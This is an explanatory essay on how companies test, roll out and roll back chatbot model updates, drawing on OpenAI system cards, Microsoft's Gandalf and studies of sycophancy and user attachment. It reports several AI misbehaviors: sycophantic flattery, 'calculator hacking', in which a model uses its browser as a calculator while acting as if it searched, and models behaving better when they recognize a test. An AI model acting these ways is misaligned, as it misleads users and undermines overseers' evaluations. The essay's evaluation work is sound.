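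GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.985 on the mental health version, which means 98.5% of its replies complied with policy. If violations were independent, a conversation of 20 replies would have a 26% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.985²⁰). Violations probably cluster in particular conversations, which would lower that figure, but a company should still report the share of conversations with a violation as well as the share of replies. Neither figure would describe ordinary use, because these simulated users are deliberately difficult.

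Test settings also matter. OpenAI ran the safety tests for its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 at the lowest reasoning settings, which it says account for the vast majority of use. This was sensible, since extra reasoning hid misbehavior in one of the models Kaplan trained.

A company can keep these tests in a fixed suite and rerun it after every change to the model or its prompts. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends including important tasks and previous failures. Testers check the new answers for broken rules, such as a weaker refusal or a new factual error, but don't require them to match the old answers word for word. OpenAI similarly tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) that it had found earlier. A fixed suite is good at catching known faults that return but poor at finding new ones. Persona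 vectors may flag a shift during training, but only in traits that researchers have chosen to measure.

### Replaying real conversations

Real conversations cover situations that test writers would not think of. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes OpenAI's method for using them. The researchers take a stored conversation, remove the old version's last reply and have the candidate version write a new one. Automated graders measure known kinds of misbehavior, and a separate audit looks for new kinds. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real traffic to check their forecasts.

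Researchers analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing identifying information. In 13 cases, the rate of a kind of misbehavior rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replaying conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while OpenAI's deliberately difficult prompts did so in seven.

Replays were less successful at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, they did no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. But assuming no change can never reveal a regression, so replays are still more useful for deciding whether to release an update.

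Williams and colleagues' worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay system and the live one, so a replay needs the same harness and settings as the product. The method did better with GPT-5.1, where this behavior first appeared. The researchers' later audit found the behavior in replays that OpenAI could have run before release.

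Models are also less likely to recognize a replay as a test, which matters because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labeled about 99–100% of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.1% of replays and 5.4% of real conversations.

A replay can miss changes that build up over a conversation, because the candidate writes only one reply and the old version wrote everything before it. If a new version becomes slightly more flattering with each turn, a replay shows only one step of that change. In early experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but it might for flattery. The study also left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

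Agents that edit files or send messages are harder to replay, because the company cannot let an untested model act on live systems. In an experiment with its staff's Codex sessions, OpenAI used another model to simulate the tools' responses. The simulator had access to the original session and a matching copy of the code. When a detector had to pick the real session over a simulated one, it chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, close to chance.

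Outsiders can replay WildChat, a public collection of older ChatGPT conversations. Forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data.

OpenAI also has models search past conversations for signs that a user's mood worsened. Conversations with these signs are roughly twice as likely to violate the Model Spec, according to OpenAI. The search should be better at catching forgetfulness or unhelpfulness than flattery, since flattery may leave the user pleased.

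### How much a clean result proves

Even a test with no failures leaves some uncertainty. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent prompts all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a test of n prompts produces no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. This is known as the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A thousand prompts without a failure rule out only rates above about 0.3%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000, which would still affect many people in a default model, takes about 30,000 prompts without a failure.

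The prompts must be independent and resemble real use. Thirty thousand rewordings of 100 questions give much weaker evidence than 30,000 different conversations. If the grader detects only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. If it wrongly flags 1% of good answers, people will have to check about 300 false alarms in 30,000 answers.

Detecting an increase in a rare failure takes even more data. A company would need about 235,000 prompts for each version to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from 2 in 10,000 by the usual statistical standards. Some failures are so rare that even a large replay would probably miss them. One that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

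Testers can find more failures by choosing difficult prompts. They then learn how the versions compare on those prompts, but not how often either one fails in ordinary use. OpenAI gives this warning about the safety scores in its system cards.

### Releasing a model with known regressions

A company also has to decide how large a loss it will accept. OpenAI's system cards show that it sometimes releases a model after measuring a regression. GPT-5.3 Instant is a good example because it replaced what OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) calls "ChatGPT's most-used model". On difficult safety prompts, where higher scores are better, the results were mixed:

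| Subject | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | OpenAI's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.926 | 0.866 | Regression |
| Self-harm | 0.923 | 0.895 | Regression |
| Graphic violence | 0.852 | 0.781 | Low statistical significance |
| Violent wrongdoing | 0.965 | 0.926 | Low statistical significance |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 0.832 | 0.921 | On par or improved |

The failure rate for sexual content rose from 7.4% to 13.4%. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT has other safeguards against such content. This defense is reasonable if those safeguards catch the additional failures, but the card includes no results for the complete product. A company needs to test both the model alone, to learn what the update changed, and the complete product, to learn what users will see.

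For self-harm, OpenAI said it had seen no increase in undesirable responses during online experiments, and promised to investigate why these results differed from those of the offline tests. It did not say how many relevant conversations the experiments included. If there were only a few hundred, the experiments could easily have missed a small increase.

The card also reports that the model's score for handling possible medical emergencies fell by 10.1 percentage points. It got worse especially at deciding when to ask for more information before sending someone to get care. Its overall score on the same health benchmark fell by only 1.3 points. OpenAI gave no reason for accepting the larger drop.

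Other cards contain similar disclosures. In November 2025, OpenAI reported "light regressions" in GPT-5.1 Thinking for harassment, hateful language and sexual content, and said it was working to improve them. It also reported that the model did worse on self-harm prompts that included images. When GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, it scored lower than its predecessor on extremism, hateful content and self-harm. OpenAI said that most of the regressions were not statistically significant.

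A regression that is not statistically significant may still be large. Suppose the graphic violence test for GPT-5.3 Instant had used 200 prompts, an invented number, and the company had compared the two scores without pairing the answers. The 95% interval for the change in score would run from a slight improvement to a fall of nearly 15 points. A better release rule would require evidence that any loss is small, such as a 95% interval that excludes a fall of more than two points. If the interval is too wide, testers have to collect more data.

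Sometimes the test is wrong. GPT-5.5's score for hateful content fell from 0.943 to 0.868, and OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. OpenAI was right to investigate, but a company that checks only disappointing scores will correct the errors that lower its model's score and miss those that raise it. It should also check a sample of passing responses the same way, then rescore both versions.

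Changes in testing methods can make old scores useless for comparison, a problem the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained about in *GPT-5.6*. A company can avoid this by retesting the current version with the new method. The GPT-5.3 Instant card compares the model with the latest versions of its predecessors instead of relying on their launch scores.

Pass marks should also prevent gains in one area from excusing serious harm in another. Abbas and colleagues propose fixed limits for severe failures that apply regardless of better performance elsewhere. Under that rule, reviewers judging GPT-5.3 Instant's self-harm result would not give it credit for improving on nonviolent wrongdoing. A company could still weigh small losses in style or ordinary accuracy against larger gains, provided it decided in advance how much each counted.

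## Releasing an update in stages

An update can pass every test and still have a fault that the tests didn't cover. Companies limit the damage with a staged rollout, in which a small share of users gets the update first and more follow if nothing goes wrong. CrowdStrike adopted this practice for its configuration files only after one of them crashed millions of computers. For each stage, a company has to decide who gets the update, what to measure, how long to wait and what result would stop the release.

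In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a faulty new version fails on 20% of requests. If it receives only 5% of the traffic, 1% of all requests fail. Engineers call the part of the service that runs the new version a canary, after the birds that miners used to detect poisonous gas.

### Who gets the update first

Companies can try an update on four kinds of groups:

| Group | What it can detect | What it is likely to miss |
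|---|---|---|
| Staff | Obvious faults, and odd behavior that nobody wrote a test for | Faults in uses that are rare at work, such as seeking comfort |
| Opt-in testers | Problems in a wider range of uses, with detailed descriptions | How common a fault is, because volunteers differ from other users |
| Random users in an A/B test | Differences in anything the company measures, even ones too small for a user to notice | Harm the company does not measure, very rare harm and slow effects |
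| A growing percentage of users | Rare failures, overloaded servers and problems in particular countries | Slight changes in conduct, unless a random group stays on the old version |

In *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, Uber researchers Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019) distinguish A/B tests, which are used to learn whether a feature succeeds, from rollouts by percentage, which are used to learn whether it makes something worse. A rollout can still include a random comparison. In the Uber example, 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and finally 100% of users get a feature on successive days. Until everyone has the feature on the last day, an equally large random group keeps the old version for comparison.

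A company testing a chatbot should assign each person to one version for the whole test. Google warns that a canary's response can change a user's next request, which the old version may then handle. This is bound to happen in a chat, because earlier replies are part of the model's input. If the new version opens a conversation with flattery, the old version may continue in the same tone, which would make the two versions look more alike than they are.

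What to measure depends on the stage. Google suggests starting with the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes, and adding subtler ones as the group grows. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* notes that a 1% sample can reveal a fivefold increase in crashes but is too small to detect subtle changes. Whether 1% is too small depends on the size of the service, however, since 1% of a billion users is 10 million people.

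### How Microsoft's Gandalf stops bad updates

The best-documented evidence for staged rollouts comes from cloud computing. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Gandalf*, describe the system that decides whether updates to Microsoft's Azure cloud may continue. Azure had more than 300 deployments a day, so when something broke, engineers could not easily tell which update to blame. Gandalf works in four steps:

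1. It groups error messages into types and looks for unusual increases compared with the past 30 days.
2. It counts each fault as a vote against any component updated on the same machine beforehand, with more weight for recent updates. A fault that came before an update counts in that update's favor.
3. It checks whether the fault is concentrated on machines that received the suspected update.
4. It estimates how many machines and customers the fault affects, and stops the rollout if the impact is large enough.

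Gandalf runs a fast analysis and a slow one. The fast analysis covers faults within an hour of each deployment and takes about five minutes to reach a decision. The slow one covers 30 days and takes about three hours.

Over eight months, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the software that hosts customers' virtual machines. About 92% of its alarms were correct, and no bad update to this software caused a high-impact outage. It stopped 99.2% of the suspicious rollouts before they reached the main production regions. It also cut deployment time by more than half, partly because managers no longer had to settle every alarm by email.

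Li and colleagues report that Gandalf had 99.8% recall for Azure's management services, but this figure is too high. Recall normally means the share of real faults that a system catches. Gandalf raised 37 correct alarms and missed two faults, so its recall was 37 out of 39, or 95%. The reported figure seems to treat the two misses as a share of all of the more than 1,200 deployments, most of which had no fault to catch.

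One network update did not start crashing machines until 24 to 72 hours after deployment, too late for the fast analysis to catch. In another case, a team insisted that its update had not caused the failures, and the release manager asked to bypass Gandalf's decision. Gandalf raised the same alarm at the next stage, and the team then found that its update was responsible.

Other companies also report benefits, though with less evidence. The navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*.

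Gandalf detects faults through the error messages, crashes or other technical traces they leave. A flattering reply leaves no such trace, so a company has to grade conversations and compare how often each of the two versions flatters users.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose a grader flags 1.0% of the old version's replies as sycophantic, and the company wants to be able to detect a rise to 1.2%. If the old rate is *p*₁ and the new one *p*₂, the number of independent observations needed in each group is approximately:

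*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. With *p*₁ = 0.010 and *p*₂ = 0.012, the result is 7.84 × 0.021756 / 0.000004, or about 42,600 per group.

Detecting rarer harms takes much larger groups. For a harm a hundred times rarer, detecting the same 20% rise, from 0.010% to 0.012%, takes about 4.3 million observations per group.

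This assumes a perfect grader. If the grader also wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, false alarms outnumber real cases by about a hundred to one, and the test needs about 400 million observations per group. For very rare harms, checking the flagged replies a second time is therefore more practical than enlarging the test.

The observations also have to be independent, and replies to the same person are not. Someone who asks for reassurance every day will get more flattering replies than someone who asks for spreadsheet formulas. If each person contributes *m* replies and the correlation between two replies to the same person is *ρ*, the required number of replies grows by a factor of:

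1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

With 20 replies per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9. The company then needs about 124,000 replies per group, from about 6,200 people. If it treats the replies as independent, a harmless update has about a 25% chance, instead of 5%, of causing a false alarm.

Zhao and colleagues correct for this by dividing users into ten groups and recalculating the result ten times, leaving out a different group each time. The more the ten results differ, the less certain the overall figure is. A simpler remedy is to count users instead of replies, measuring the share who received at least one flagged reply.

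Checking the results repeatedly also causes false alarms. If a company applies an ordinary 5% test after each of ten equal batches of data and stops at the first significant result, a harmless update has about a 19% chance of failing. Zhao and colleagues use a sequential test, which requires stronger evidence at each check. In simulations with Uber's data, they checked for differences every hour for a week. With the correction for repeat users, fewer than 5% of harmless changes caused an alarm.

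### When users prefer the worse version

A test with enough people can still favor the wrong version if it measures only approval, as OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o update did. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows how approval can mislead. In the study, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Some used a sycophantic chatbot, which endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did, and others used a non-sycophantic one.

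People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also rated themselves as 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. The version that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published in *Science* included three experiments with 2,405 participants in total.

These experiments measured intentions after a short exposure, so they do not show that people apologized less. But a company that looked only at approval and willingness to return would have wrongly chosen the sycophantic chatbot, and a larger test would have made it more confident in that choice.

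One remedy is a counter-metric, a second measure that should get worse if the main one is improving for a bad reason. In this experiment, willingness to repair the conflict served that purpose, since it fell as approval rose. A company that tracks how often people return could also track how often the model endorses a bad plan. A poor result on the counter-metric has to be enough to block a release, or a rise in usage may outweigh it.

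### Effects that take weeks

Some harm may appear only after a short test has ended. OpenAI acknowledged in April 2025 that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most of them had 12 conversations about personal problems with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had made sycophantic, neutral or challenging. People who used the sycophantic version consistently found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterward. But they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who used the neutral version, averaging 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They spent about as much time with others as before, so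 usage data would probably not have revealed the change.

Early in the study, people using the sycophantic version became more inclined to seek its advice, while their feeling that the chatbot understood them kept growing. A two-day test could have caught the early change if it had included the right question, but it could not have shown whether the change would last.

The difference in social satisfaction was about 0.2 standard deviations, which a survey can detect with only about 400 people per group. An update that makes a model slightly more flattering would probably have a smaller effect. If the effect were a quarter as large, the survey would need about 6,300 people per group, which is still very few for a company with a billion users. But people who answer surveys may differ from those who ignore them.

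To find slow effects, a company can keep a holdout group, a random set of users who stay on the old version for weeks or months after everyone else gets the update. Analytics at Meta's *Notifications* (2023) describes a year-long test in which Facebook sent some people fewer notifications. Their use of Facebook fell at first but slowly recovered, and by the end of the year they were using it more. After a short test, the company would have rejected a change that benefited both it and its users. Slow effects can also make a bad change look good at first.

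Averages can also hide harm to a small group. In research with OpenAI, MIT Media Lab found that people who were prone to attachment or saw the chatbot as a friend were more likely to experience negative effects. These findings are correlations, but they suggest which groups to check. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI found that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A test with 42,600 people per group would include about 30 such users in each group, while a test with a million per group would include about 700. The company should identify these users from conversations they had before the test, because the update may change what people write.

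Subgroup checks cannot replace the overall comparison. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the effects of sycophancy were not concentrated among people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or greater trust in AI. A company that checked only vulnerable users could miss a small effect on everyone.

Expert review can catch faults that nobody thought to measure. The evidence for it is mixed and comes mostly from individual cases. OpenAI's Model Behavior team was right about the flattering GPT-4o update when the A/B test was wrong, but the Azure team that dismissed Gandalf's alarm was wrong about its own update. Experts should therefore be able to stop a release, but they should have to investigate an unfavorable measurement before dismissing it. They should also read random conversations from both versions.

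### The case against slow rollouts

Gradual releases can also make a fault harder to find, as Lorin Hochstein, who works on software reliability, argues in Surfing Complexity's *The hidden trade-offs of fine-grained progressive rollouts* (2025). Hochstein accepts that a gradual release is better if the company notices the fault during the release. But if nobody notices until the release is complete, engineers look for when the trouble began. A sudden release leaves a sharp change in their graphs, while a gradual one spreads the change over days, which makes it harder to connect with the release.

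Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the company catches faults during the rollout. Suppose catching one early saves the equivalent of *S* days of harm to all users, while missing it adds *D* days of diagnosis at full exposure. If *c* is the chance of catching the fault, the gradual release is better when:

*c* × *S* > (1 − *c*) × *D*

If *S* is three days and *D* is six, the company has to catch more than two thirds of faults. That may be realistic for crashes but not for flattery or forgetfulness that nobody measures, so the objection is stronger for AI behavior than for ordinary outages. The calculation slightly understates the benefit of gradual releases, because even an undetected fault reaches fewer people in the early stages.

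Companies can reduce the problem by recording which version produced each reply. In Google's example, the canary's errors were barely visible in the total but obvious once engineers separated the results by version. A holdout group lets a company continue this comparison after the rollout ends. Without one, the company can only compare current results with earlier ones, which Google warns is risky because usage changes over time, for instance between weekends and working days.

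Google also strongly advises running one canary at a time. Klein and colleagues describe locks that prevent rollouts from overlapping and delays that keep their effects distinct. Anthropic had neither safeguard in the spring of 2026, when three overlapping changes to Claude Code looked like one general decline.

Hochstein prefers a few large steps, such as one region at a time. Azure's experience supports this. One update failed only in a region in the south of France, where it was incompatible with another component, and Gandalf stopped it after it affected three subscriptions. Chatbot users in different regions, however, also differ in language and in what they ask, so a company should choose users at random within each region to avoid mistaking a difference between countries for an effect of the update.

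### A release plan for a billion users

The following plan is for retraining a default model that a billion people use each week. Before the first stage, the company randomly chooses 10 million people, or 1%, as a holdout group that keeps the old version until 12 weeks after the general release. Each new random stage includes everyone from the previous ones. At each random stage, the company draws equally large random samples, of at most 10 million people each, from the people who have the update and from the holdout group, and compares them over the same days.

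| Stage | People with the update | Length | Condition for continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 5,000 | 3 days | Someone has investigated every serious objection |
| Opt-in testers | 50,000 | 7 days | Reviewers have read the complaints and tested for any new fault they describe |
| First random group | 100,000 (0.01%) | 2 days | No marked rise in crashes, delays or refusals |
| A/B test | 1 million (0.1%) | 14 days | No meaningful rise in flagged replies; experts find no serious new fault |
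| Test for rare harm | 10 million (1%) | 7 days | No rise in confirmed severe harm, overall or among vulnerable users |
| Wider release | 100 million (10%) | 2 days | No fault specific to a language or country |
| Half of users | 500 million (50%) | 2 days | Servers cope with the load; a survey finds no loss of social satisfaction |
| General release | 990 million (99%) | 12 weeks | Surveys and counter-metrics remain stable compared with the holdout group |

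The company reaches general release after 37 days. A fault that harms one user in 10,000 would affect about 10 people in the first random group, 100 in the A/B test and 1,000 in the test for rare harm. At general release it would affect 99,000.

The A/B test needs a numerical threshold for a "meaningful rise." Suppose 1.0% of people on the old version receive at least one flagged reply during the test. With a million people in each group, the margin of error for the difference between groups is about 0.03 percentage points. The company could therefore require a 95% confidence interval that excludes a rise of 0.05 points or more. Running the test for two full weeks would cover each day of the week twice.

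The test for rare harm has enough people to detect a 20% rise from a rate of one in 10,000 if someone confirms the flagged cases. By the end of the half-release stage, the million people from the A/B test will have had the update for at least 25 days, slightly longer than Ibrahim and colleagues' study lasted. The company can survey several thousand of them and of the holdout group before it commits to a general release.

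A plan with this many checks will sometimes stop a good update. If ten independent checks each have a 5% false-alarm rate, a good update has a 40% chance of failing at least one. A failed check should therefore pause the rollout while the company repeats the measurement on new users, unless the harm is serious enough to justify an immediate rollback.

Thirty-seven days is too long for an urgent repair. If the old version gives dangerous medical advice, the company should shorten the stages and skip the holdout group, which would leave 10 million people with a known fault. For routine updates, the schedule allows about one release every five weeks. If the company releases another update before the 12 weeks are over, the holdout group should skip that one too. The comparison will then measure the combined effect of both updates, including any gradual drift that was too small to halt either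 release.

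## Deciding when to roll back, and to what

Pausing a staged release keeps an update from reaching more people, but those who already have it still face its faults. The company may have to return them to an earlier version. It has to decide what evidence justifies a rollback, how to limit harm in the meantime, which version to restore, how to check that version and what to tell users.

### Setting a trigger before release

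Google's engineers plan for a rollback before they release anything. Hilton (2017), in *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, advises them to ask in advance what they would do about a catastrophic, debilitating or annoying bug, because a release will eventually have one. When a team at Google finds or reasonably suspects an error, it rolls back first and investigates afterward, and nobody treats a request to roll back as an attack on the person who wrote the code.

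A rollback is safer than releasing a quick repair on top of the faulty version, but only if the rollback works. Engineers make mistakes under pressure from a manager, and Hilton has seen hasty repairs at Google fail to fix the original problem or make things worse. A team that has not needed a rollback for a few weeks should do one anyway, so that it discovers any problem with the process while the current version is healthy.

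This advice assumes that engineers can recognize an error, that the previous version was sound and that users will hardly notice the switch. These assumptions often fail when the fault is in the model's tone. Some users will always find a default model too warm or too cold, so a company that rolled back on any reasonable suspicion would never stop rolling back. It may never have tested the previous version for the same fault. A practice rollback would needlessly change the chatbot's personality for millions of people, so the company should practice on staff accounts.

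Setting the trigger in advance is still good advice, but a trigger for tone has to be based on the difference between versions. Suppose a holdout group keeps the old version, and graders flag 1.0% of its replies as sycophantic. The company could decide before release to roll back if the new version's rate reaches 1.3%. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 20,000 graded replies in each group, each from a different user's conversation. A company can collect that many from a default model within an hour.

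### Monitoring alarms and user complaints

In June 2025, OpenAI rolled back an o4-mini snapshot less than a week after release because automated monitoring detected a rise in content flags, which presumably mark text that may break OpenAI's rules. The snapshot was meant to improve the length of responses.

OpenAI did not disclose how large the increase was, when the alarm first went off or whether the flagged replies were harmful. The change in length may have contributed to the increase. If the snapshot's replies were 30% longer and each sentence was as likely to be flagged as before, flags would rise by about 30% even though the content was no worse. Reverting was still reasonable, because losing the better response length was a small loss.

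Users complained about the flattering GPT-4o update, and OpenAI began rolling it back four days after its release began. Monitoring was not obviously faster than complaints, and its main advantage is that it can catch faults users don't report.

| | Automated monitoring | User complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes or hours for common faults, longer for rare ones | Hours for absurd answers, weeks for forgetfulness |
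| Coverage | Only faults that have a detector, but including replies that users enjoyed | Anything people notice and dislike, including faults nobody expected |
| False alarms | Changes in reply length, in what people ask or in the detector itself | Dislike of an intended change, fading novelty or a fault elsewhere in the product |

Complaints can point to the wrong cause. When GPT-5 launched on August 7, 2025, many users thought the model was poor. The next day, Altman said that ChatGPT's router had been broken for part of launch day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Returning to older weights would have hidden the problem without fixing the router. Before a rollback, someone should spend a few minutes checking which parts of the system changed most recently.

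### Reverting now or waiting a day

Suppose a company suspects that an update is faulty and can either revert now or collect evidence for another day. Let *P* be the probability that the fault is real, *H* the harm it does in a day and *F* the cost of reverting an update that was fine. If another day would settle the question, waiting has an expected cost of *P* × *H*, and reverting now has an expected cost of (1 − *P*) × *F*. The cost of reverting an update that really is faulty is the same either way, so it cancels out. The company should revert now if:

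*P* × *H* > (1 − *P*) × *F*, or *P* > *F* / (*F* + *H*)

Suppose the fault would give a million people a bad answer each day. The update's improvements would help 400,000 people a day, and a needless rollback would delay them by five days, so *F* is two million. If a bad answer and a missed improvement matter equally, *H* is one million, and the company should revert now only if it is more than 67% sure of the fault. If a bad answer is ten times as serious, *H* is ten million, and the company needs to be only 17% sure.

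Often another day will not settle the question. If the new evidence has only a 50% chance of clearing a sound update, and the company would otherwise revert it, waiting avoids only half of *F* on average. The threshold then falls from 17% to 9%. Faults of tone are often hard to settle by waiting, because more complaints may not show whether the model is worse or just different. Waiting for certainty is therefore a poor policy when the possible harm is serious.

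The company can also reduce the harm caused by waiting. It can prepare the rollback while it collects evidence, which saves time if the switch is slow. Or it can immediately return a random half of users to the old version, which halves the harm and lets the company compare the two versions directly.

### A prompt edit, old weights or retraining

A company can respond to a faulty model in three main ways:

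| | Edit to the system prompt | Return to the old weights | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | The same night in April 2025 | About 24 hours in April 2025 | Two to three weeks in OpenAI's quickest known corrections |
| Reach | Only products that use that prompt | Every product the company switches back | Every product that gets the new model, and later models if the company also corrects the training data |
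| Side effects | May overcorrect or leave much of the fault in place | Loses the update's improvements and brings back older faults | May cause new regressions |

OpenAI said its April 2025 prompt edit was meant to mitigate "much of the negative impact", but did not publish any measurement of how much it helped. A company should run its sycophancy tests with the edited prompt within hours. If the flagged rate falls below the trigger and good plans still get praise, the company has time to choose a rollback target carefully.

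A prompt edit is a poor permanent fix when training caused the fault, because the tendency is still in the weights and may reappear wherever the prompt is missing. Retraining can remove the tendency, but rushing it carries the same danger as Hilton's hasty repairs.

### Choosing and checking the version to restore

Developers usually roll back to the previous version, but it may share the fault. When OpenAI replaced HH with GG, it restored a version that was itself sycophantic. Warning signs may have appeared even before GG, which dates from late March 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Altman and other OpenAI leaders received an influx of emails that month from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Some of those emails may concern an earlier version. A fault can also pass between generations through training data, as the goblins did with GPT-5.5, and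 then there may be no recent version without it.

Rolling back also gives up real improvements, such as HH's gains in science and mathematics, and can lose far more correct answers than it recovers, as with Llama 3.1. It may make the model less safe, too. For example, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant lacked the training in responding to distress that OpenAI added in October.

Sometimes the old version is unavailable. The company may have reassigned its servers to newer models, and large models are expensive to keep running. When OpenAI limited GPT-4.5 to Pro subscribers in August 2025, Altman said it "costs a lot of GPUs".

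The old version may also be unable to read data saved by the new one. Hilton's remedy is an extra release. Suppose a new chatbot will store users' memories in a new format. The company first releases the old chatbot, changed only to read both formats, then converts the memories, and only then releases the new chatbot. If the new one misbehaves, the company can return to the modified old chatbot without losing anyone's memories.

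These problems are a reason to test at least two earlier versions. Suppose graders flag 6% of the faulty version's replies as sycophantic, 4% of the previous version's and 2% of those from the version before that. Suppose also that the three versions solve 80%, 78% and 72% of a set of mathematics problems, respectively. If the company's limit for sycophancy is 3%, only the oldest version qualifies, and its mathematics score is eight percentage points lower than the faulty version's. A company that restores the middle version for its better mathematics score is accepting a known fault and should start retraining at once.

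Testers should run each candidate with the prompt, tools and memories it will have after the rollback, since that combination may never have run before. They should also repeat the sycophancy test on real conversations afterward, because a rollback announcement alone doesn't show that the problem is fixed. After OpenAI's rollback, Adler asked whether ChatGPT was "actually fixed now".

### How people react when a chatbot's personality changes

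Some users become attached to a chatbot, so any change in its personality can upset them, even if it corrects a fault. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School has studied this through updates to Replika, an AI companion app. In February 2023, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors, Replika removed erotic roleplay worldwide without warning. Companions that had returned users' advances now replied "let's change the subject".

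De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analyzed 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13% of posts) before the removal to 63 (0.65%) after it. Negativity did not rise similarly in early 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023. Seven weeks after the removal, Replika let people who had joined before February restore their original companions.

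*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a larger study that De Freitas later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The study covers 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after the Replika change and the launch of GPT-5. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. The study also includes seven surveys with 1,452 participants, according to *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (Ru, 2026).

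Reddit users are not typical of all users, and the people who post after an upsetting change may differ from those who posted before it. In the earlier Replika study, the total number of posts quadrupled. The ChatGPT figures may reflect complaints about the broken autoswitcher as well as attachment.

An experiment by De Freitas and colleagues avoids some of these problems. They asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. For some the companion stayed the same, and for others it became cold and rejected them. Half of each group also read that they could return to the original. The table gives their average agreement, out of 100, with statements about mourning their companion:

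| | No way back | Option to return |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turned cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

The option to return to the earlier version made the cold companion easier to accept, but mourning was still far higher than among people whose companion had not changed. The option also raised mourning when nothing had changed, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference. In a further experiment with 302 users, even an update that only improved the companion's understanding of language raised mourning, from 13.9 to 21.4. Participants were reacting to imagined updates, so the numbers may not match what people feel when a real companion changes.

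*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 real changes across companion apps and general chatbots, using 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments. After an average change, the odds that a post contained anxious language rose by 10%. The odds of suicidal language rose by an estimated 11.5%, though the 95% interval runs from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. Reactions were worse when a change removed or restricted something that sustained users' relationship with the chatbot. Relative to their earlier level, the odds of suicidal language were about 46% higher after such changes than after others.

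Do and colleagues put the flattering GPT-4o update in the milder group because users still had the same model. They put GPT-4o's removal in August 2025 in the more serious group. They counted words in online communities, not diagnoses, and did not separately measure the effects of a rollback.

Users' attachment to a flattering model is a reason for a company considering a rollback to act early. Few people will have built a relationship with the model after three days, but many may have after six months, and removing the flattery will feel to them like losing someone. *F* in the comparison above therefore grows with every week the version stays in use.

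### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

OpenAI underestimated this attachment when it launched GPT-5. It removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT at the same time, and old conversations reopened in the nearest GPT-5 model. Willison (2025) points out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no notice period. The next day Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By August 12 all paying users could select it again, but free users could not. Altman also said that OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" before removing it again.

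Altman wrote that people's attachment to particular models seemed "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits*. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analyzed 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o protest and found that users grieved the loss of GPT-4o much as people grieve for a friend who has died, The Decoder reported. Because the posts came from a protest, they cannot show how common that reaction was.

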